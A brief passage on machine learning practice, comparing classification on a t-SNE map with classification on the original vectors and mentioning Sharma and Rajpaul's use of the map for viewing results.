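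Classifying on the map can work better than classifying with the original vectors when those vectors are noisy and the classes form clear clusters, because t-SNE filters out some of the noise. If it does not work better, the practitioner can classify with the original vectors and use the map only to view the results, as Sharma and Rajpaul did.
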